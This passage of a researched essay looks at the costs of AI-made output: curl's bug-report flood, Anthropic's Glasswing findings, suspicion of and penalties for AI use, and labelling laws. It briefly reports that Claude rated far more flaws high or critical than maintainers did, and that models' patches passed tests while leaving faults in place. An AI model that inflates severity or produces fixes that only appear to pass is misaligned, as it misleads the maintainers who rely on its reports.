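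In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Trials and tests give newcomers a better chance than track records do, because they show what a person can do now. Interviews probably favour people who speak confidently, who are not always the best at the work.

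All these methods take time. Some employers are trying to save time by having AI conduct interviews, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable*. A client with a $100 job and sixty applicants is unlikely to interview them all, and is more likely to choose from the few with many good reviews.

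## Who pays for checking the extra output?

The people who receive the extra output do most of the work of checking it. AI has made bug reports, scientific papers and work memos very cheap to produce, but someone still has to check whether they are sound, and the sender seldom pays for that person's time. Better AI does not remove this work. The developers of curl, a widely used piece of free software, came under more pressure after AI-written bug reports became good than when most of them were rubbish.

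### A minute to write, an hour to check

Suppose an editor has 40 hours a week to assess submissions and needs an hour for each. Thirty careful people each send one submission a week. Then other people start sending eight more a week, which AI writes for them in a minute each. The editor now spends eight more hours a week assessing submissions that took their senders eight minutes in total to produce.

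The careful senders also pay, because their work now waits in a longer queue. In the simplest standard model of a queue, submissions arrive at random and some take much longer to assess than others. The average time from arrival to decision is then

average time = 1 / (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals)

If reviewers can check 40 submissions a week and 30 arrive, the wait is four working hours. If 38 arrive, it is twenty. The eight extra submissions took other people eight minutes to produce, and they make everybody wait five times as long. If more than 40 arrive each week, the queue keeps growing.

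The editor can read faster, but then she will accept some bad work and reject some good. She can also stop reading. If each submission takes an hour to read and a good one is worth ten hours of her time, reading is worthwhile only if at least one in ten is good. Below that share she does better to stop, and the remaining good submissions go unread. This damage can occur even if she thinks as highly of authors as she ever did.

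### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain copies of it. Anyone can read its code and report a flaw. In April 2019 the project began to pay for reports of genuine security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Reports came in through HackerOne, a website that handles them for many projects.

Bad reports were common from the start, but the developers could dismiss them quickly. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, noticed a change at the end of 2023, when a stranger reported a memory error in polished English and attached a proposed fix. Stenberg spent far longer on it than he would have on a badly written report. He read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the error, asked the reporter several questions, and closed the report that afternoon as an AI's invention.

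By July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports to curl's security team had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15 per cent in earlier years. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report took three or four members of the team between half an hour and three hours each. Even at the lowest of those figures, the team spent about 30 hours for every genuine vulnerability, up from about ten. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

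Senders, by contrast, could expect to gain from reports that were probably wrong. Over its lifetime the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each. Somebody whose AI-written report had a one in a hundred chance of being right could expect to earn about $11.50 on average for a few minutes' work. A wrong report carried almost no penalty, since HackerOne lowered the sender's reputation score but the sender could open a new account.

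Stenberg tried to discourage such reports before giving up on the bounty. In May 2025 he announced that reporters would have to declare whether they had used AI and that he would ban anyone who sent slop (quoted in Willison 2025). According to LWN, a news site about free software, the declaration worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting they had used AI. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours (ITPro, *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*), and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

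The reward alone cannot explain the increase in reports to curl. According to HackerOne's figures, reports to other projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem but does not know why curl suffered more than the others.

### When the reports became good

Reports declined after the bounty ended, then returned in March 2026 in greater numbers and of much better quality. Between 15 and 16 per cent described genuine vulnerabilities, and many others identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

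When a reader asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers on more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, so better AI is probably the main cause. The removal of the reward, which his reply overlooks, may also have driven away the least careful senders.

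The share of reports that identified a genuine flaw was now about the same as before the slop arrived. The work still grew, because curl received twice as many reports as in 2025, and a genuine report creates more work than a false one. Someone has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a fix, find when the flaw entered the code and publish a warning to users. In May 2026, when curl was receiving more than one report a day, Stenberg wrote that he was working longer hours than ever and that his wife had voiced concern for the first time.

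Some of this work was clearly worth doing. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its new scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Most findings matter far less. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, and the developers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the weakness it described. Eleven of the bugs still needed attention when Stenberg wrote.

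Stenberg points out that many AI findings depend on combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose. He cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if curl refuses to register a genuine one in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and have somebody else register it. An almost harmless flaw can therefore take hours at curl and more at every company that tracks the catalogue.

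AI might also do the fixing. Many of the scanner's reports came with a proposed fix, but usually a person still had to read a long report and write the correction. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a test by the password company 1Password in which two leading models seldom completely repaired six serious, complicated flaws. Some of their fixes passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Newer models have since replaced both, and the test used difficult cases, so the results are weak evidence about routine repairs today.

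Automated output does much less harm where a machine can check it. At curl, about 200 automated jobs test any proposed change to the code before a person looks at it, and in January 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI-written changes had not been a problem. A security report is only a claim, so no such test exists for it. Stenberg now asks reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. The sender then does part of the checking, and a developer can run the program in much less time than it takes to search the code for an error that may not exist.

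### More flaws found than fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The company also reports flaws in open-source software to the volunteers and staff who maintain it, and lists the findings in a public ledger. In November VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in that ledger, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, and another 1,654 that were duplicates (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

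The ledger's count of 217 patched flaws is probably too low. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) lists 629 patched out of 5,087 reported by 2 November. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that the counts already differed in the summer, when the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. Since then the dashboard's count has risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15, which suggests that the ledger is slow to record fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

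Even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had fixed only one reported flaw in eight by November. That was up from one in sixteen in May, when the dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled between those dates, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Some of those reports were only weeks old in November, and maintainers may reasonably decide never to fix a harmless flaw.

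Anthropic pays for some of the checking. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and it hires six outside security firms to reproduce them before it reports them to maintainers. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 per cent of them to be real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company's capacity for human review as the bottleneck. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

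However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. The firms' 94 per cent also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and maintainers have to sort these out. Of the flaws rated by both maintainers and Claude, Anthropic's model, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. An exaggerated rating pushes a minor report ahead of more important work.

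### Checking a colleague's work

The same burden arises in offices, where it is harder to see because nobody counts the reports. In September 2025, researchers from BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University used the term "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers, and 40 per cent said they had received some in the past month. Respondents reported spending an average of almost two hours dealing with each case.

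The researchers used respondents' own pay to value this time at $186 a month for each person affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The figure depends on respondents' memory of how long they spent and their guesses about which documents AI had written. It also leaves out the time senders saved, so it is not a net loss. BetterUp had a commercial interest in a large number, since it sells employers help with how their staff work together.

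About half of the respondents thought less of a colleague's ability after receiving workslop from them. An office worker knows who sent the memo, so the sender loses some reputation and has a reason to check the next one, though the reader still loses the two hours. curl's developers usually know only a sender's pseudonym, so a careless sender has less to lose.

### Caps, deposits and closed doors

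A recipient who cannot check everything can limit how much comes in. In 2023 Amazon limited its self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. That still allows more than a thousand books a year, so the cap would affect hardly any novelists, but it also does little to reduce the total. Amazon's 300,000 new e-books a month could come from fewer than 3,500 accounts publishing at the cap.

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before a journal accepts them, set a much tighter limit on 1 October 2026, allowing each submitter two papers a month. A limit on each person does nothing about extra papers from people who submit only one or two a month, and co-authors can take turns as submitter. The cap mainly affects people who upload many papers alone, who may be careless or simply productive, while somebody with a single worthless paper gets in as before.

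A deposit that is refunded for good work falls on bad work more directly than the tax on AI volume that Zhang and Zhang propose. Suppose curl still paid $1,150 for a genuine flaw and charged reporters $50, refunded if the report was right. Somebody with a 1 per cent chance of being right would lose about $38 on average by reporting, while a careful researcher with a 60 per cent chance would gain $670. But without a reward, the careful researcher would lose $20 on average. Stenberg rejected the idea for now because collecting money from many countries is difficult and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings. People with little money or no easy way to pay abroad would be put off first.

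Instead of asking for money, some projects accept work only from people whom a trusted contributor has vouched for. arXiv has long required many first-time submitters to find an established author to endorse them. This moves some of the checking to somebody who may already know the newcomer and who risks embarrassment by recommending a fraud. It also shuts out capable people who don't know anyone in the field, much as reliance on track records does on Freelancer.com. A certification mark could save recipients the same work without requiring a personal connection, if somebody pays for the inspection.

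curl tried closing altogether. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, and Stenberg reported in August that the developers had felt relief within days and returned to work they enjoyed. Honest researchers had to wait, and so did users, without knowing what they were waiting for. The serious flaw that Anthropic's researcher reported in September would have had to wait too if she had found it in July.

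Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw against curl's users. He would like more of the companies that build curl into their products to pay for developers. During the July closure, only paying customers could still get a response, which gave these companies a reason to pay, but no new ones signed up.

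## Does suspicion of AI fall on people who did not use it?

Yes, people often mistake human work for AI output, and in experiments they think less of the maker when they do. It is less clear that honest sellers lose much money this way, or that other people's bad AI work is the cause. Careful AI users and AI developers can also suffer for what others in their group have done.

### Real work that passes for AI

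In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some people saw the original agency photograph and others a close AI copy, with or without a credit line. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47 per cent said AI had made it. Adding the credit lowered the figure only to 43 per cent.

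People had to answer yes or no, so many may have been guessing. But those who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to have signed up for the site's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. They also rated the site as less accurate and less trustworthy. If suspicion caused the whole gap, the site lost about one in nine sign-ups because readers mistook a real photograph for an AI image.

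However, the cause may run the other way. Readers decided about the newsletter before they answered the question about the picture, and those who disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake. To check this, Adena and colleagues used the "AI-generated" label, which they had assigned at random. The label made people more likely to believe that AI had made the picture, and those it persuaded thought less of the site. The estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect. The label changed the beliefs of only about one person in ten, so even a real effect would have moved sign-ups by about one percentage point, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

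In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and presented some of them as AI-written. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), readers trusted the hosts less only when they believed that humans had written some profiles and AI others, not when they thought AI had written them all. If the result carries over to other markets, a trade suffers most while some of its members use AI and others don't, as in most trades that sell words or pictures today.

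Where some writers use AI and others don't, readers also suspect people who did not use it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes six later experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, in which more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. Readers who distrust text that sounds like AI therefore probably distrust human writers about as often as AI users.

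AI can also make people harsher judges of work they know a person made. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, participants who had just interacted with an AI rated a stranger's picture caption lower than did those who had just interacted with a person. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation and appeared in both studies that looked for it. This is a clear spillover, since the caption writers had nothing to do with the AI. But it is weak evidence about reputation, because the raters did not suspect the writers of using AI and nothing suggests that the AI had done poor work.

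### Whose work people suspect

People tend to suspect that AI made work they do not like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and then named a favourite. The median reader got 60 per cent right. Readers thought a human had made their own favourite 77 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for other readers judging the same pictures. The link between liking a picture and thinking a human had made it was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

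Readers named their favourite last, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they already believed were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before judging who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human wrote it.

An illustrator whose pictures delight people is therefore fairly safe from suspicion, whether or not she uses AI. Someone who produces merely competent work without AI is more likely to be told that it looks like AI. Beginners probably suffer most, as they did in the milk scandal and on Freelancer.com.

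Outside the laboratory, some Amazon reviewers have also wrongly accused books of being AI-generated. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for 78 bestsellers. In 36 of them the reviewer accused the book of being AI work, and seven of those reviewers gave no reason. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Others had better evidence, such as garbled pictures in a colouring book or an author who did not seem to exist.

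Six of the accusations were about study guides for computer-security exams. Reviewers objected to the prose but did not point to anything that only a machine would produce. Such guides follow the published list of exam topics, so human-written ones are formulaic too. Dibia also compared reviews that made the same strong complaint about shallow content. Reviewers blamed AI in 13 per cent of those about AI books, and in 4 per cent of those about gardening, history or self-help books. Books about AI may contain more AI text, but their subject probably also makes readers more likely to suspect it.

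The accusations did not visibly reduce the books' sales. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, and the others had a median rank of 7. But Dibia looked only at books on bestseller lists, so any book that suspicion had kept off the lists would be missing from the data.

A false suspicion can do more harm where one reader's judgement decides the outcome. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) compares admissions staff's suspicions with the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. Of the essays that staff thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero classed 68 per cent as AI. If GPTZero was always right, staff were wrong about nearly a third of these essays. Staff gave much lower scores to essays they considered "very likely" to be AI-written.

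Detectors could clear some of the innocent, and their false alarms can be rare. Pangram, the detector that Reimers and Waldfogel used, flagged hardly any e-books from before ChatGPT. But the chance that an accused person is innocent also depends on how many real users the detector misses. Suppose that 10,000 students each hand in an essay, that AI wrote 3,000 of the essays, and that a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones, which is 70 essays. The more AI essays the detector misses, the larger the share of flagged essays those 70 make up.

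| Share of AI essays that the detector catches | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent among the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2,910 | 70 | 2% |
| 3% | 90 | 70 | 44% |

In a test that Dibia cites, leading detectors caught 97 per cent of the literary prose that an AI wrote from a plain prompt, and only 3 per cent of the output of a model that had received extra training on one author's books. Few students train their own models, so the 3 per cent rate is an extreme case. Still, as AI users get better at avoiding detection, a larger share of the people a detector accuses will be innocent, even if it accuses human writers no more often than before.

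### What people lose by admitting AI use

People who disclose that they used AI lose trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the university's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less.

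Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers who saw the label assumed AI had done all the work, which is one likely reason.

Colleagues react in much the same way. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. According to a poster on the first studies, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), observers judged employees who got help from AI more harshly than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real money at stake, people who did not use AI hired AI users less often. Frequent users, however, preferred candidates who used AI daily,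 according to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*. The penalty may therefore shrink as more managers use AI.

The penalty does not depend on the quality of the work. In *Research*, a working paper on hidden penalties at work, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Engineers who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. Because the reviewers were reacting to a belief, an author they wrongly suspected would presumably lose as much. In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found that people also pay AI users less. Their 13 studies included real payments to gig workers.

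A translator who corrects every line of a machine draft gets the same treatment as one who sends it out unread. If clients distrust AI users because careless ones have let them down, the careful translator is penalized for other people's slop, which is a reputation externality. But Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the lower pay to the belief that AI users put in less effort and contribute less to the result. Clients who think that way would pay less even if no AI user had ever delivered bad work. The experiments show that the penalty exists, but the claim that slop causes it is only an inference.

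### Why the honest pay for other people's silence

Many people who use AI say nothing about it. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched 56,585 economics working papers for statements of AI use and ran a detector of AI-like prose on the same papers. Only about one in eight of the flagged papers issued after 2022 contained such a statement. Some authors who made no statement may not have used AI, since the detector measures only resemblance, and others may not think light editing needs a mention. Most of the statements Fourie found were about coding, data and analysis, not writing.

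Fourie suggests that authors also stay silent about using AI when they fear for their reputation. If so, teams should disclose more readily than single authors, because nobody can tell which member of a team used the tool. An economist's papers that disclosed AI use had slightly more authors than the same economist's other papers, but the difference was not reliable once Fourie corrected for the number of tests. Fear of stigma is a plausible reason for the silence, but Fourie's data do not establish it.

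When people don't disclose that they used AI, whatever their reason, part of the penalty for using it falls on people who did not. Suppose clients would pay €100 for an illustration they knew was made without AI and €80 for one they knew was made with it. If 40 of 100 illustrators use AI, and clients know the proportion but not which illustrators they are, clients pay €92 for everyone's work. Compared with full disclosure, the 60 who do not use AI lose €8 each and the 40 who do gain €12 each, a transfer of €480.

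If one user in eight discloses, as in Fourie's papers, five illustrators admit to using AI and get €80, while the price of everyone else's work rises only to about €92.60. The remaining users therefore have little reason to disclose. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. If an exposed illustrator gets €70, staying silent still earns more on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 56 per cent, which a weak detector will not achieve.

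### One AI company's failure

AI developers may also share a reputation. In experiments on government services, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that one AI system's failure lowered people's trust in other AI systems, and that people generalised from it more than from a human official's mistake. Many people now use several AI assistants by name and may tell them apart better than those participants could.

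In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that a disaster at one AI developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, and compares such a disaster to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Each developer then has too little reason to prevent one, as in Winfree and McCluskey's apple trade.

Developers are easier to trace than apple growers, since customers know whose assistant they use. A company that caused a disaster would face lawsuits and lose customers, some of them to rivals, as some Volkswagen buyers went to BMW. Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive than apple growers to prevent ordinary failures. That incentive is weakest for an accident so bad that the public turns against AI in general, which is what worries Trout.

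Trout proposes a specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others inspected. Trout expects this to need a legal mandate. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

### When suspicion helps makers whom people know

General distrust can send customers towards a seller they already know. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In early 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two picture quizzes. One group had to say which pictures AI had generated and got 28 per cent right. The other had to say which country each photograph was taken in and got 88 per cent right.

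The readers who had struggled to spot AI pictures became more worried about misinformation and trusted every news outlet slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet they visited its site 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all news less reliable but harms careful outlets less. For example, a careful paper's errors might rise from one story in twenty to two, while its rivals' errors rise from four to ten. Readers would be right to trust the paper less, but they would have more reason to read it because the gap between it and its rivals has widened.

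The result is encouraging mainly for established outlets. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, and occasional readers did not visit more often. The experiment covered only one newspaper, so it cannot show whether less familiar outlets lost readers. Almost a year later, a different sample of readers showed no extra worry about misinformation.

Labelling AI images can make human work more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images. When half of those AI images carried a label, people became more confident that the events in the genuine, unlabelled photographs had happened. The gain was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is the opposite of what a loss of shared reputation would produce.

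In many experiments people also value work more when they think a human made it. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Readers favoured whatever was labelled as human-written, and AI models acting as judges had the same bias. According to Columbia Business School, people in another set of experiments valued art labelled as human-made more highly only when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made. If that holds in general, human artists benefit from the label only when buyers have AI work in mind.

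This preference has not yet turned into reliable income. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 73 per cent of people said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not have to spend any money. In *Creative destruction* (2026), an experimental market for games, buyers had to price the games. They valued AI-designed games 6.8 cents higher than human-designed ones when they did not know who had made them, and 6.0 cents higher when they did. People may care more about the maker of a painting than about the maker of a game.

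*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites the best evidence from a real market, which is Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI images. Cara shows that some artists want a separate place to show their work, but there is no evidence yet that buyers pay a lasting premium for work shown there.

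## Do labels on AI-made work help buyers and honest sellers?

Labels on AI-made work are of limited help to buyers and honest sellers, because sellers can usually leave them off without anyone noticing. The European Union, China and California now require some labels, but the EU does not require visible ones on most of what novelists, translators and programmers sell. Even an honest label about how a work was made doesn't show the buyer how good it is.

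### Why good sellers ought to speak up

If buyers can check a claim, economic theory predicts that good sellers will make it even if no law requires them to. Suppose five sellers offer work worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and proving its quality costs nothing. If no one offers proof, buyers pay the average, 60, so the sellers worth 100 and 80 do better by proving their quality. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the seller worth 60 offers proof too. That leaves an average of 30, and the seller worth 40 follows. Only the worst seller offers no proof, and buyers correctly pay 20 for that work.

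Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both developed the argument economists call unravelling. Milgrom imagines a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because buyers can test it or because the law punishes false advertising. A buyer who notices an omission assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

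If this worked for AI, the 60 illustrators in the earlier example who draw without it would prove that they do and get €100 each. Clients would assume that illustrators who offered no proof used AI, and would pay them €80. Nobody would lose money because others stayed silent.

But a client usually cannot check how an illustrator made a picture. Anyone can label a picture "no AI used", and clients who have met false claims will discount true ones. Proof also takes time, for example to film oneself drawing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure is possible only if disclosing never costs a seller more than the work is worth. In the five-seller example, if proof costs 25, the seller worth 20 will not pay for it. The seller worth 40 would keep only 15 after paying, but can get 30 if both stay silent. An honest illustrator who threw away her sketches is in a similar position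 because she has no proof to show.

The order in which sellers disclose is also a problem. Unravelling starts with sellers who have good news, but under an AI-labelling rule, sellers with what buyers consider bad news have to disclose first, and they lose trust by doing so.

Buyers may also overestimate quality when sellers disclose nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or hide it, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should show the number. About 95 per cent of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most players with a 2 hid it and earned more by doing so, because the other player tended to guess too high.

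Players reached the predicted result only when they learned the true number after every round and sometimes played the other role. Telling them how often people in general hid each number was not enough. A business that buys one translation a year gets far less feedback than those players, so it probably won't learn to be suspicious of a missing label.

### The reward for hiding

A disclosure rule with penalties can supply the missing incentive to disclose, but cheating becomes more attractive as more people comply. In the example of the illustrators, an AI user who disclosed got €80, while one who stayed silent got about €92.60 if undetected and €70 if exposed. A €50 fine would make disclosure the better choice if the chance of exposure was above about 17 per cent, compared with 56 per cent without a fine. But if nearly all AI users then disclosed, clients would trust unlabelled pictures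 and pay almost €100 for them. With the same fine, disclosure would then be the better choice only if the chance of exposure was above 25 per cent.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled AI disclosure rules on a platform that takes a share of its creators' revenue and can't reliably detect AI content. They conclude that the platform should require disclosure only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and does little to improve quality. If it is very good, the rule keeps creators from using a tool that would improve their work, because viewers value labelled work less. Creators as a group are worse off under the rule even when the platform gains.

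That last part depends on viewers continuing to mark down AI work after it has become good. If viewers stopped, the label would do creators little harm, and creators would have less reason to hide their use of AI. But the experiments on disclosure suggest that people penalise AI use even when the work is identical.

### What people do with honest information

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how buyers choosing among AI systems use information that nobody can fake. In each of 30 rounds, 330 people had to judge a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for right answers. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 15 per cent.

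Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others, given partial disclosure, saw an accuracy score, but a third of the poor systems scored as well as the good ones. Under full disclosure, which the researchers tested only when nine systems were poor, people also saw the quality of the data behind each system and could identify the good one with certainty.

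The table gives the chance of a right answer under these settings. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own. The last column combines people who saw only names with people who saw accuracy scores, because the two groups delegated about equally often.

| Poor systems out of ten | Right answers, system picked at random | Right answers, system picked from the high scorers | Decisions people delegated |
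|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

People should have delegated every time when there were three poor systems and stopped delegating when there were nine. They adjusted in the right direction but much too little, even after 30 rounds of feedback on whether each answer was right.

The accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid poor systems. People who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten when three systems were poor, and 0.8 more when six were. With nine poor systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With full disclosure, people got about three more answers right out of ten than with no disclosure, yet they still delegated only 57.7 per cent of decisions. They lost about five right answers in thirty by making the rest themselves. Erlei and colleagues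 suggest that people kept these decisions because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI.

Even an incomplete label helped, which is encouraging for labels in general. But the sellers in the experiment were simulated, so they could not withhold a bad score or pick a flattering test. The scores also measured quality, whereas most labels on AI-made work only show where it came from.

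### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its duties fall on providers, who supply AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work. A private person who posts an AI picture for fun has no duty to label it, but somebody who regularly earns money that way does count as a deployer. These are the parts that concern AI-made work:

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exemptions |
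|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | Cases where it is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video | Put machine-readable marks in the output and offer a way to detect them | Source code, very short outputs, standard editing |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Add a label that people can see or hear | A lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
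| Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Add a visible label | Text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility |

Legislators postponed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market. An amending regulation of 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), part of a wider simplification of the AI rules, gave providers of these systems until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

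In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines with examples of what needs a label. An AI-written fantasy novel doesn't need one, nor do most product descriptions or a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client. A self-published AI book about climate change does, unless a competent person has reviewed it. An AI picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, but a cartoon of talking mice advertising cheese does not. AI music in the style of an existing artist gets the lighter labelling duty. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, concludes that the vast majority of AI-assisted work falls outside the rules.

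These exemptions fit the law's purpose of protecting people from deception and manipulation, since readers know a fantasy novel is fiction. But the complaint that cheap work debases a trade concerns a different kind of deception. If a client pays for a careful translation and privately receives unchecked machine output, these rules require no visible label because the text hasn't been published. Source code needs no mark at all, although careless AI output has burdened programmers, including curl's developers.

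China's rules go further. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels as well as hidden marks in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. The rules cover text, images, sound and video. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden mark and flag posts they suspect are AI-generated. Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label if they accept the duty to label it themselves.

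California's AI Transparency Act covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text. Providers must embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The act exempts services that provide games, films or television not made by their users. A 2025 amendment moved the start to 2 August 2026 and gave large platforms until 2027 to show users the hidden data.

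### How often labels appear and marks survive

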